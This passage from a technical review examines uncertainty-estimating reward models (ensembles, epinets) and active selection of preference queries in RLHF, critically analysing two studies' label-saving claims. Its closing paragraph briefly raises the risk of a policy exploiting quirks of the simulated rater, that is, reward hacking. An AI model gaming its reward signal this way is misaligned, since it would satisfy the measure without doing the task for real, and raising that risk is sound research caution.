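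Additive constants may have harmed the Thompson sampling rule in particular. This rule drew one ensemble member and chose the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward, but the 16 comparisons generally concerned different posts, and preference labels do not determine how rewards for different prompts compare. The variance rule also failed, even though it used choice probabilities, which these constants do not affect.

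The correlation of 0.36 is also hard to interpret without knowing the highest achievable value. That value is below 1 because even perfect uncertainty estimates would predict the typical size of an error, not the exact error on each comparison.

### The heads that researchers have used

Dwaracherla and colleagues use ten MLP heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on top of a frozen Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. Two settings control how much the heads differ. An output scale, chosen from 0.1, 1 and 10, sets the spread before training, much as the prior scale does in an epinet. The second setting, λ, controls how strongly training pulls each head toward its starting weights, and therefore how much of that spread remains after training. They make λ inversely proportional to the number of labels collected so far.

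Pulling weights toward their starting values is the simpler of two ways to keep an ensemble diverse. In the grid experiment described earlier, it worked much worse than the other way, adding fixed prior networks. The reward-model experiments do not compare the two.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same design in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. They place 20 MLPs of the same size on a frozen 0.4-billion-parameter transformer and set λ to 0.5 after a coarse search. Their published formula subtracts the penalty, which would push the weights away from their starting values, but the text describes a pull toward them. One of their selection rules measures uncertainty as the variance of the reward difference across heads, so additive constants cancel.

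Asghari and colleagues use a larger head with three parts:

- a point-estimate MLP with two hidden layers of 1,024 units
- 100 trainable MLPs of the same size, which they call differential networks
- 100 fixed prior networks with two hidden layers of 256 units

Index 0 selects the point estimate. For an index from 1 to 100, the model adds the outputs of the differential network and the prior network with that number.

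They also train the backbone, but only through the point estimate. After each batch of 64 choices, they update the point-estimate MLP and the backbone together, as in an ordinary reward model. They then freeze the backbone, which has the same effect as the stop gradient in an epinet, and update each differential network on the same choices.

Training the backbone changes the prior networks' output for a given response, even though their weights are fixed, because they take the backbone's embedding as input. The uncertainty that the designers set at the start may therefore drift during training. Freezing the backbone avoids this but limits the model to features learned before preference training.

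In all three designs, every head learns from the same labels without bootstrapping, so the model may be overconfident where raters disagree, as in the example with four measurements.

### Testing the ten-head model

Dwaracherla and colleagues checked whether their head's uncertainty estimates were informative before relying on them. They trained an ordinary reward model and the ten-head ENN on 40,000 queries each and compared their log-losses. The marginal losses were similar, but the ENN had a much lower joint loss under dyadic sampling.

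The number of weights does not explain the difference. In the same experiment, widening the ordinary model's MLP in steps from 128 to 2,048 units per layer brought no substantial improvement, even though the widest version has more weights than all ten small heads together.

The test also partly avoids the problem of copied labels. The paper scores the joint predictions using the simulated rater's choice probabilities rather than one recorded label per query, although it does not explain how repeats of a query get their labels. It calls the result a "sanity check", which is fair because an ordinary reward model is the easiest baseline to beat on joint loss. The paper does not test any other ENN this way.

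They also varied the number of heads and measured the trained system's win rate, which is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers its response to Gemini Nano's. The win rate improved with more heads but leveled off at around ten. This suggests that a very large ensemble, which an epinet is supposed to imitate with less computation, may perform little better than an ensemble of ten.

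However, the experiment used double Thompson sampling, which draws two indices and queries the response that each ranks best. This method needs diverse heads but not a precise estimate of variance. Rules that look for the pair with the most variable choice probability need a more precise estimate. If the heads' outputs are roughly Gaussian, a variance estimated from K of them has a typical relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 47% for ten heads and 14% for 100. Asghari and colleagues choose the most variable of the 120 possible pairs of sixteen responses. With errors of 47%, the pair with the highest estimate would often not be the most variable one. This may justify their use of 100 heads, but they do not report results for other numbers of heads.

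### What an epinet head would look like

An epinet for rewards would use the formula that Osband and colleagues give for classification, with a single output. Let φ be the last-layer embedding of a prompt and response. Then

r(x, y | z) = μ(φ) + g([φ, z]) · z + α p([φ, z]) · z,

where μ is an ordinary reward head, and g, p and α are the learnable MLP, the prior network and the prior scale, as before. With the settings from ImageNet, g and p would each have one hidden layer of 50 units and 30 outputs. Training would use the comparison loss above.

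The additive-constant problem takes a simple form here if g and p do not depend on z. Let w = g + αp be the total index weights for one response and w′ those for the other. The two scores have variances |w|² and |w′|² and covariance w · w′. Their difference has variance |w − w′|², which does not change if the same vector is added to both w and w′. With w = (3, 4) and w′ = (3, 3), the scores have standard deviations of 5 and 4.2, but their difference has a standard deviation of only 1.

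This version also gives the exact variance of the reward difference without drawing any indices. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* similarly makes its epinet linear in z to speed up the calculation of its uncertainty sets. With a linear epinet, however, the rewards can only have a Gaussian distribution across indices.

### Counting parameters

Asghari and colleagues cite the *Gemma 2* (2024) report for their nine-billion-parameter model. According to that report, the model has 9.24 billion parameters and an embedding of 3,584 numbers. An MLP that reads d numbers, has two hidden layers of h units and outputs one reward has

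dh + h² + 3h + 1

parameters. With d = 3,584, this is 4.72 million for a width of 1,024, 0.98 million for a width of 256 and 0.48 million for a width of 128.

Dwaracherla and colleagues do not give the width of Gemini Nano's embedding, so every head in the table is on the Gemma 2 backbone. The smaller of the table's two epinets has the ImageNet settings and a linear head for μ. The larger has the layer widths of Asghari and colleagues' head, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units in each of μ and g and two of 256 in p.

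| Head | Trainable parameters | Fixed parameters | Total as a share of the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten MLPs (Dwaracherla and colleagues) | 4.8 million | None | 0.05% |
| Point estimate, 100 MLPs and 100 prior networks (Asghari and colleagues) | 476.9 million | 98.4 million | 6.2% |
| Small epinet | 0.19 million | 0.18 million | 0.004% |
| Large epinet | 9.5 million | 1.0 million | 0.11% |

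The 6.2% is higher than the "well under 5%" increase in parameters that Asghari and colleagues report for their head. The 100 differential networks alone add 5.1%. The total would fall below 5% only if the MLPs' input vector had fewer than about 2,700 numbers, or if the head differed from the published description in some other way. The paper does not show its calculation. Either figure is small, but 6% is the better estimate for the design as described.

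### What an epinet could save

An epinet is still far smaller than an ensemble of heads. The large epinet has about 1/55 as many parameters as Asghari and colleagues' head, and the small one has fewer than a single MLP from the ten-head model.

The saving in total size hardly matters once the particles share a backbone. Replacing the 100-particle head with the large epinet would shrink the whole reward model by about 6%, and replacing the ten small MLPs would shrink it by about 0.05%.

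The saving in computation is even smaller. A transformer performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). For a prompt and response of 500 tokens, the Gemma 2 backbone needs about 4.2 trillion multiplications, not counting its embedding table. The heads run only once, on the final embedding, and the 201 MLPs in Asghari and colleagues' design need about 0.6 billion in total, or 0.014% as many. A thousand draws from the small epinet would need about 0.4 billion if the system recomputed everything for each draw, so the epinet would save little computation compared with the 201 MLPs.

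An epinet would therefore be worth using in a reward model only if it gave better uncertainty estimates. Its advantage on images was over ensembles without prior networks, whereas Asghari and colleagues' head includes them. Showing an advantage on preferences would require training both kinds of head on the same backbone with the same labels, then scoring them on joint predictions and label savings.

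### No epinet reward model so far

No published reward model trained on preference comparisons appears to have an epinet. *RewardUQ*'s survey of earlier work lists several kinds of ensemble, dropout, Bayesian approximations and models that predict their own variance, but no epinet. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares its reward model with fourteen other ways to estimate uncertainty, none of which is an epinet.

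The closest examples learn from feedback other than comparisons. The Facebook system that Jeon and colleagues tested learns from people's behavior, but each label records whether one user watched one video. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds an epinet to a network that estimates the future reward of an action. In both cases, the training data determine the level of each prediction, so a shift in the predictions that varied with z would raise the loss, and training would remove it. Training on comparisons would not remove such a shift, so an epinet's designers would have to measure uncertainty on reward differences or add a centering penalty.

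## Choosing which responses to compare

An uncertainty head saves labels only if a program uses its estimates to choose queries. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared two selection rules that use such estimates with two that do not, keeping the prompts, the language model and the simulated raters the same.

### The experiment, step by step

The experiment runs in rounds. In each round, an agent, which consists of a selection rule and a reward model, goes through five steps:

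1. The agent receives 32 random prompts from the training part of Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, a collection of requests to an AI assistant.
2. Gemini Nano writes 100 candidate responses to each prompt.
3. The selection rule picks two of the 100.
4. A simulated rater chooses between the two.
5. The agent adds the 32 new comparisons to a buffer that holds the latest 3,200, and trains its reward model on random batches from the buffer.

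The updated reward model then helps to select pairs in the next round. Collecting 40,000 labels takes 1,250 rounds.

The simulated rater is another reward model, built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human choices from Anthropic's data. It computes a reward for each response, turns the difference into a Bradley–Terry probability, and picks a response at random using that probability. In about 75% of held-out human comparisons, it gives the higher reward to the response that people chose. Dwaracherla and colleagues made the simulated rater larger than the agent's model because human preferences may be more complex than the agent can represent.

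The evaluation uses 2,048 prompts from a separate part of the dataset. For each prompt, Gemini Nano writes 100 responses and the agent picks the one its reward model scores highest. The simulator then computes the probability that a rater would prefer this response to a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano. The average of these probabilities is the agent's win rate, so 0.5 means no improvement. Averaging probabilities instead of simulated choices makes the measurement less noisy. The published curves are averages over five random seeds.

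Picking the best of 100 candidate responses is a substitute for training the language model, which would need far more computation and careful tuning. The number of candidates controls how far the system can move from Gemini Nano's usual behavior, much as a penalty does in ordinary policy training.

### Four selection rules

Passive exploration is the usual practice in RLHF. It ignores the reward model and compares two random responses:

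```
draw y from the language model
repeat:
    draw y′ from the language model
until y′ differs from y
return y, y′
```

Boltzmann exploration uses an ordinary reward model with one reward per response. It favors responses with high rewards:

```
draw y₁, …, y_N from the language model
for each n:
    weight_n = exp( r(x, y_n) / τ )
draw two different responses, with chances
    proportional to their weights
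return both
```

The temperature τ controls the strength of this preference. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its weight is 2.7 times as large at τ = 1 and about 22,000 times as large at τ = 0.1. A very high temperature reduces the rule to passive exploration, and a very low one nearly always selects the two highest-scoring responses.

Infomax uses an ENN. It looks for the pair whose choice probability varies most across indices:

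```
draw y₁, …, y_N from the language model
draw indices z₁, …, z_M
for each pair (n, n′) and each index z_m:
    P[n, n′, m] = σ( r(x, y_n | z_m) − r(x, y_n′ | z_m) )
return the pair whose P has the largest variance over m
```

The published listing divides one raw reward by the sum of the two, which doesn't give a valid probability when rewards are negative. The Bradley–Terry form above matches the rest of the paper. The experiment used M = 30 random indices even though the ENN had only ten heads, so each head had about a 4% chance of being left out of a given calculation. Using every head once would have taken less compute and been more precise.

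Double Thompson sampling also uses an ENN, but it looks for responses that might be the best:

```
draw y₁, …, y_N from the language model
draw an index z
i = the response with the highest r(x, y | z)
repeat up to K times:
    draw a new index z′
    i′ = the response with the highest r(x, y | z′)
until i′ differs from i
if i′ is still the same as i:
    draw i′ at random from the other responses
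return i, i′
```

The experiment used K = 30. Ten heads can rank at most ten of the 100 candidates first, so the rule nearly always picks from 45 or fewer of the 4,950 possible pairs. If all ten heads rank the same response first, the rule compares it with a random one.

The method comes from *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016). A dueling bandit is a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly shows a user two options and learns only which one the user prefers. Wu and Liu measured regret, which grows whenever the algorithm shows an option worse than the best. To keep regret low, their algorithm must eventually pair the best option with itself, so they allowed both draws to select the same option. Comparing an option with itself gives no information about preferences, so the version for language models draws again when the two draws match.

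Wu and Liu also used confidence bounds to rule out unlikely winners. Without them, the algorithm could keep choosing an option that beats nearly every opponent by a wide margin but narrowly loses to the true winner, which beats everyone by a tiny margin. No such option can exist if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the response with the highest reward then has the best chance of beating any given opponent. Dwaracherla and colleagues use a simpler rule without the bounds.

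### A worked example

Suppose an ENN has two equally likely indices and must choose between four candidate responses:

| Response | Reward under index 1 | Reward under index 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | −3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −3 |

The Bradley–Terry formula gives these choice probabilities:

| Pair | Probability of choosing the first, index 1 | Probability of choosing the first, index 2 | Variance |
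|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.053 |
| A and C | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.003 |
| A and D | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.0004 |
| B and C | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.0004 |
| B and D | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.003 |
| C and D | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.205 |

Infomax selects C and D because the probability of choosing C over D varies between 0.05 and 0.95. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, since A ranks first under index 1 and B under index 2. C and D rank below A and B under both indices, so a system that returns only its best response would never return either.

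However, with only two indices, the query about C and D is better. The rater's choice identifies the correct index with 95% probability, and the index shows whether A or B is better. This raises the expected reward of the returned response from 2.5 to 2.95. A label on A and B identifies the correct index with only 73% probability and raises the expected reward to 2.73.

The result reverses if the two questions are unrelated. Suppose there are four equally likely indices, one for each combination of the A and B rewards with the C and D rewards. Infomax still selects C and D, but the label now gives no information about A and B, so the expected reward stays at 2.5. Double Thompson sampling still raises it to 2.73. Infomax is therefore a good rule only when learning about poor responses also teaches the model about good ones.

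Infomax would waste only one label in this small example. After a label on C and D, the variance for that pair falls to 0.037, below the 0.053 for A and B, so the next query about these four responses would compare A with B. But a prompt with 100 candidates has many more pairs of poor responses, and the agent makes only one query each time it draws a prompt.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) makes a related criticism of methods that consider only the width of an uncertainty range. A reward difference may be very uncertain even though its sign is already clear, in which case another label won't change which response the model scores higher. In the example, the difference between A and C is either 6 or 2, while the difference between A and B is either 1 or −1. A rule based on the variance of reward differences would therefore rank the pair A and C above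 the pair A and B, even though A scores higher than C under both indices. Infomax mostly avoids this error because the sigmoid compresses large differences. But Zhao and Jun want to order every pair correctly, so for their goal C and D are still worth comparing, though they would not be if only the best response mattered.

Boltzmann exploration uses only average rewards, which are 2.5 for A and B and −1.5 for C and D. At a low temperature it also selects A and B, without any uncertainty estimate. The two methods differ when we add a fifth response, E, whose reward is 4 under index 1 and −2 under index 2. E averages only 1, but it would be the best response if index 1 were correct. Double Thompson sampling compares E with B. At τ = 0.1, Boltzmann exploration gives E a weight about three ten-millionths as large as A's, so it would almost never select E to test whether it is good.

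### Results

All three active rules led to faster learning and higher win rates than passive exploration. Double Thompson sampling did best. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax collects information whether or not it helps to find good responses. Based on the worked example, this might matter only later. An untrained head has yet to learn general preferences, such as whether raters prefer short answers, and comparing two poor responses can still help it learn them. Once it has, more of the remaining uncertainty may concern details of poor responses that have no bearing on good ones. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

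The main result is that double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many label queries to reach the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. The reduction was smaller at lower win rates, and Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it might reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions. They also say that the plots are not conclusive, and 40,000 simulated choices are very weak evidence about billions of real ones.

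Double Thompson sampling saves labels but not computation. Passive exploration needs about 60,000 responses for 30,000 queries, while double Thompson sampling needs about 300,000 for 3,000 queries because it generates 100 candidates per query. Generating five times as much text is worthwhile when people provide the labels, but it would be less attractive if a cheap language model did.

### How much of the gain needs uncertainty

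The gap between passive and Boltzmann exploration is the gain from active selection without an uncertainty estimate. The further gain from Boltzmann exploration to double Thompson sampling depends on the ENN, and Dwaracherla and colleagues describe it as a large improvement. Infomax used the same kind of ENN but ended far behind double Thompson sampling, so this gain also required a suitable rule for using the uncertainty estimates.

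Boltzmann exploration was a fairly strong baseline. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried eight temperatures from 0 to 1,000 and found that low ones worked best. They also tested a variant that always includes the highest-scoring response and uses the Boltzmann rule only to choose the other. It did no better, even with its temperature tuned separately. Together, these tests cover comparing the two best responses, the best with a random one, and two random ones.

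The double Thompson sampling agent had ten heads and the Boltzmann agent had one, so some of the gap could come from averaging ten predictions instead of from better queries. Training ten heads on randomly selected pairs and measuring their win rate would have separated the two effects, but this control is missing. The extra heads probably did not help much on their own, because the two kinds of reward model made similarly good marginal predictions in the test described earlier.

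The benefit of active selection without uncertainty estimates also seems to depend on the setting. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a rule without an ENN, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The rule first picks the prompts on which the language model's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest difference in the rewards implied by the model's own probabilities.

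Across models with up to seven billion parameters, this rule raised win rates little or not at all over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. In some training runs, it did prevent a small model, Gemma-2B, from losing much of its general ability. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs from a well-pretrained model are already informative enough.

This is a warning about active selection in general, but it is weak evidence about ENNs, because neither the unpredictability of responses nor the size of the reward difference measures epistemic uncertainty. Responses may be unpredictable because a prompt has many good answers, and a large reward difference often marks a pair the model can already rank.

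### Recovering from an early mistake

Dwaracherla and colleagues also followed one test prompt through training. The simulator preferred the response that the double Thompson sampling agent eventually chose over the Boltzmann agent's response 57.5% of the time.

At some points in training, both reward models wrongly gave the first response less than a 50% chance of winning. However, the ENN was uncertain enough that two standard deviations above its average prediction was still more than 50%. After 40,000 queries, the ENN's prediction had risen above 50%, while the Boltzmann agent's remained below.

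The paper attributes the recovery to the ENN's uncertainty, which led the agent to keep collecting relevant labels. The prompt came from the test set and the agent never asked a rater about it, so the correction had to come from labels on other prompts. This would fit the explanation, but a single prompt can't show that uncertainty caused the recovery. The error was also small. Someone asking raters about this pair directly would need roughly 180 labels to distinguish a 57.5% preference from an even split.

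### Limits of the experiment

A simulator supplied all the labels in the experiment. Two of its labels for the same query agree about 62% of the time, less often than the InstructGPT labelers did. The simulator's agreement rate has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across queries. If raters split 75 to 25 on a query, one label provides about 0.19 bits about which response the majority prefers, compared with 1 bit if they all agreed.

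In another way, the simulator is easier to learn from than people are, because its choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a single reward function that never changes. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret most of its randomness as disagreement between raters, but real raters may form groups with consistently different tastes, which no single reward function can represent. The same simulator labels the training queries and judges the final responses, so learning its quirks raises an agent's score.

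Simulated labels also let the researchers tune each agent without human raters. They tried several regularization strengths and numbers of training steps for every agent, and several output scales for the ENN agents. Infomax benefited from more training steps per round, while too many steps made the other agents overfit. A team with human raters could collect one passive dataset and reuse it to test every setting. But an active rule selects different queries under each setting, so a full test of each would need new labels, which the tenfold saving does not count.

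All the win-rate curves flatten as labels accumulate. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward model, which is only a small head on a frozen backbone. They expect training the backbone as well to improve performance. The buffer may also contribute, because after 40,000 queries it holds only the latest 8% of the labels. The fixed language model also limits the win rate, since even a perfect reward model could only choose the best of 100 responses from the same Gemini Nano.

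Because the curves are flat, the tenfold figure is also sensitive to small measurement errors. If passive exploration gained only 0.1 percentage points of win rate between 15,000 and 30,000 queries, an error of that size in measuring its win rate could change the estimated saving from tenfold to fivefold. If passive exploration leveled off completely, it would need infinitely many queries to match an agent that was even slightly better.

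### A later test of the same rules

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tested versions of infomax and double Thompson sampling on about 60,000 prompts. The candidate responses came from 30 language models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and another language model scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers used each rule to build a dataset, then used that dataset to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. Both gains in this table are improvements over the untrained model on standard benchmarks.

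| Rule | Average score of selected responses | Score gap within a pair | Gain from DPO | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 4.04 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 3.41 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.72 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 3.36 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |

As in the worked example, infomax chose weak responses, often from small, erratic models, while double Thompson sampling chose two strong ones. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random pairs on both measures. Infomax did worse than random pairs with DPO and about the same for reward models, where the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The best rule in the table, double reversed Thompson sampling, pairs the best response under one random draw with the worst under another. The researchers argue that a large difference in quality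 gives a clearer training signal than a comparison of two strong answers.

These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, because the tests measure different things. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether a reward model could find the best of 100 responses from one language model, which requires fine distinctions between strong candidates. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used the selected pairs to train new models and tested them on general benchmarks. With two other training methods, IPO and SimPO, double Thompson sampling did much better than it had with DPO, although it needed a large dataset.

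The newer version of double Thompson sampling also draws each response's reward separately from a range around the average of the heads, instead of using one head to score all the responses. This discards the joint predictions, so a draw may combine high rewards for two responses even if no head gives both. This version's poor results are therefore stronger evidence against comparing two excellent responses when building a general dataset than against using an ENN's indices to find the best response. Asghari and colleagues later returned to infomax for a system in which the language model itself keeps changing.

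## Learning online while the policy changes

In the 2024 experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, the language model stayed fixed while the reward model learned. Asghari and colleagues train both as the labels arrive, so each new batch of labels covers responses from the latest policy. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the performance of the ordinary method with 200,000. They project that the saving would grow to a thousandfold at a million labels.

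### One batch, step by step

The policy starts as a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no training on preferences. The 200,000 training prompts come from an internal collection and cover writing, coding, math, summarization and other tasks. The algorithm takes them 64 at a time:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. It samples each token from the five likeliest, so the responses differ.
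2. The infomax rule selects the pair whose choice probability varies most across the 100 uncertainty heads.
3. A simulated rater chooses between the two responses. The simulator is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices.
4. The 64 choices update the reward model's point estimate and backbone, and then its uncertainty heads.
5. The policy trains on four ordered pairs per prompt. These are the queried pair in both orders, and the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses in both orders.
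6. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts and trains on four more ordered pairs per prompt. These match the highest-scoring response with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest. This step needs no labels, because the reward model supplies the scores.

Asghari and colleagues measure the win rate on 1,000 held-out prompts. The trained policy and the starting model each answer every prompt, always taking the most likely next token, and the simulator judges each pair of answers.

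### The affirmative nudge

For an ordered pair of responses (y, y′) to prompt x, let p be the reward model's probability that a rater would choose y. The policy's weights move in the direction

( p − ½ + ε ) ∇ ln π(y | x) − β Σ ∇ KL( π̄ ‖ π ).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The sum runs over the tokens of y. At each token, the KL divergence compares the policy's next-token probabilities with those of an anchor, π̄, whose weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights. The number β sets the penalty's strength. Because the anchor follows the policy, the penalty slows each change but doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually move from the starting model.

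Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant ε an "affirmative nudge". Without it, the win rate rises for a number of batches and then falls, a failure they call "tanking" and report for earlier online methods in general. They also tried two other remedies, keeping a copy of the policy from before the fall and lowering the learning rate to delay it. Both led to lower win rates than the nudge.

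The paper does not explain why the nudge works, but the formula suggests a reason. Since every pair enters in both orders, the two signals for a pair add up to

( p − ½ ) [ ∇ ln π(y | x) − ∇ ln π(y′ | x) ] + ε [ ∇ ln π(y | x) + ∇ ln π(y′ | x) ].

The first part depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the policy writes the better response with probability 0.20 and the worse one with probability 0.10. If training changes these to 0.06 and 0.01, the ratio rises from 2 to 6, as intended. But both responses become less likely, and the lost 0.23 of probability goes to other responses that the reward model may never have scored. The ε part counteracts this by raising the probability of both responses.

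In standard policy-gradient methods, adding a constant to every signal makes no difference on average, because the gradients of ln π cancel when responses are sampled from the policy itself. They don't cancel here because each token is drawn only from the five most likely, so the constant nudge moves probability toward those tokens and away from unlikely ones. This would keep the policy from drifting into text it never samples, though nobody has tested whether such drift causes the drop in performance.

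### The four algorithms

Asghari and colleagues compare their method with three others, using the same starting model and simulator.

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Pair the rater sees | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | Two random responses | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Most recently retrained policy | Two random responses | After every 400 batches |
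| Online RLHF | Current policy | Two random responses out of 16 | After every batch |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | The two out of 16 whose choice probability varies most | After every batch |

Periodic RLHF retrains the reward model and policy from their starting weights each time, using all the labels so far. Shorter periods work better but require more compute. After seven periods, or 2,800 batches of labels, the reward model has trained on 400 + 800 + … + 2,800 = 11,200 batches, counting repeats. Retraining after every batch would have raised that total to 3.9 million. The online algorithms avoid this repetition by adjusting the existing weights instead of starting again.

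Offline RLHF improved as labels accumulated, but the other three algorithms did much better, and information-directed exploration did best. Offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 labels to match the win rate that information-directed exploration reached with 20,000. The paper presents win rates in graphs, without a table of values, and the graph of the main result marks 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

Periodic RLHF could not have shown an advantage at 20,000 labels, because it first retrains after 400 × 64 = 25,600 labels. Until then, all its responses come from the starting model, as in offline RLHF.

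The reduction in labels does not seem to require generating more text, unlike the 2024 reduction. The online algorithms generate 32 responses per label, 16 to the labeled prompt and 16 to an unlabeled one, so 20,000 labels take 640,000 responses. Offline RLHF generates two responses per label and, if its policy batches also have 64 prompts, two more per label while training the policy, so 200,000 labels take 800,000 responses.

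### Separating online learning from uncertainty

The tenfold figure compares the first and last algorithms in the table, which differ in much more than their use of uncertainty. Offline RLHF labels only the starting model's responses, and its update rule has no nudge. It trains the policy on random pairs, while the online algorithms also use pairs with the highest and lowest scores. Asghari and colleagues also developed each algorithm separately by trial and error. The difference between offline and online RLHF therefore comes from both fresh responses and several other improvements.

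The reward model also matters. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. The best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online algorithm.

The ENN's contribution is the gap between online RLHF and information-directed exploration. The paper describes the gains from both online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration as enormous, but it gives no label ratio for this gap, so attributing a tenfold saving to the ENN would be a misreading.

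This comparison is cleaner in one way than the 2024 one, where the agent with an ENN might also have benefited from averaging ten heads. Here the policy learns only from the point estimate, and the 100 heads are used only to choose queries. The point estimate uses an MLP head while online RLHF uses a linear one, but Asghari and colleagues found that an MLP did not help the other algorithms.

However, the queries also affect the policy directly, because the queried pair makes up two of the eight ordered pairs that the policy trains on for each label. Infomax tends to select responses that differ in substance, so the policy may learn more from these pairs even if labeling them improves the reward model no more than labeling other pairs would. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that pairs with a large difference in quality were good training data for a policy.

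The experiment also lacks a baseline that actively selects queries without using uncertainty. In 2024, Boltzmann exploration was that baseline, and it accounted for part of the gain over random pairs. A natural candidate here would be to query the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which the algorithm already identifies to train the policy.

Some of infomax's advantage may come from avoiding near-duplicates. In one published example, the task is to say whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The choice probability varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral." If 14 of the 16 responses had meant "positive", a random pair would have contained two of them 76% of the time, and the rater's choice would have revealed little more than a preference in wording. Such pairs should become more common as training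 makes the policy more consistent.

These examples come from the ENN before any training on preferences. At that stage, the variance depends only on how differently the random heads score the two embeddings. Choosing the two responses with the most different embeddings might have produced similar pairs without an ENN. The examples therefore don't show that the heads learned which preferences could already be predicted from the labels.

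### The projected thousandfold gain

To project beyond their data, Asghari and colleagues fit each algorithm's win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b).

The constant a is the number of labels at which the win rate is 0.5, and b sets how quickly the gap between the win rate and 1 shrinks. Multiplying the number of labels by 10 divides that gap by 10^b.

Write a₁ and b₁ for exploration and a₀ and b₀ for offline RLHF. Offline RLHF matches exploration's win rate at n labels when it has m labels, where

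(m/a₀)^(b₀) = (n/a₁)^(b₁).

Solving for m and dividing by n gives the gain in data efficiency:

m/n = (a₀/a₁) (n/a₁)^(b₁/b₀ − 1).

The gain is therefore a power of n, and it grows with n as long as b₁ is larger than b₀. If it rises from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, it grows 100-fold while the number of labels grows 50-fold. The exponent b₁/b₀ − 1 is then ln 100 / ln 50 = 1.18, so b₁ is about 2.2 times b₀.

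The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. Starting from the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 1.8 would give about 230-fold at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.4 would give about 2,400-fold. The projection is also sensitive to measurement error. If the offline win rate is 0.7 at 200,000 labels and b₀ is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the win rate would change the matching number of labels by about 40%. Errors of that size are quite possible with 1,000 test prompts, and the paper does not mention repeated runs.

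The projection also goes far beyond the data. A million labels is 50 times the number at which the tenfold gain was measured and five times the number of training prompts (200,000). Offline RLHF would need a billion labels to match that performance, or 5,000 times the number of prompts. A power law through the measured and projected gains would also put the two algorithms level at about 2,800 labels and offline RLHF ahead below that, so the formula probably doesn't hold over the whole range.

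A more basic problem is that the formula makes every win rate approach 1, which is unlikely because the starting model already answers some prompts about as well as possible. If no response could beat the starting model's on a fifth of the prompts, the best possible win rate on those prompts would be 0.5, and the overall ceiling would be 0.9.

When win rates near a ceiling, the ratio of labels the two methods need can take almost any value. If offline RLHF leveled off just below the win rate that exploration reaches with a million labels, the gain would be infinite. If exploration leveled off at a win rate that offline RLHF reaches with ten million, the gain would be ten. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues, which found that current RLHF methods improve little with much more preference data. A large projected ratio may therefore reflect how little offline RLHF gains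 from extra labels as much as how well exploration uses them.

The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, similarly acknowledges that exploration saves labels in this simulator but expresses doubt that the same curve would hold with real raters, other prompts or stronger models. The tenfold result deserves much more confidence than the thousandfold one, which is best read as showing that the two fitted curves have different slopes.

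### Why infomax might work better here

In a 2024 experiment, infomax performed much worse than double Thompson sampling. Asghari and colleagues use infomax again without comparing the two rules. They justify this by saying that the variance of the choice probability measures how informative a choice will be, but that was equally true in the 2024 experiment.

The changing policy may explain the difference. In the 2024 setup, every prompt came with 100 candidates from a fixed language model, so infomax could keep selecting pairs of poor responses for labeling. In the new system, training makes poor responses less likely, so later batches should contain fewer of them for infomax to select.

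The reward model now has to identify the worst responses as well as the best one, because the policy also trains on the lowest-scoring responses and learns to avoid them. If the reward model wrongly gives a good response the lowest score, training makes that response less likely. Labels on poor responses help prevent such mistakes.

Finally, 100 heads estimate variance more precisely than ten. These explanations are all interpretations, and double Thompson sampling might still have done better. Testing it would require changing only the step that selects the pair.

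### One simulator as rater and judge

As in 2024, the same simulator labels the training queries and evaluates the results, and here it also helps select the offline checkpoint. The policy now trains for thousands of steps toward whatever the simulator rewards, so there is a greater risk than before that a system gains by exploiting the simulator's quirks.

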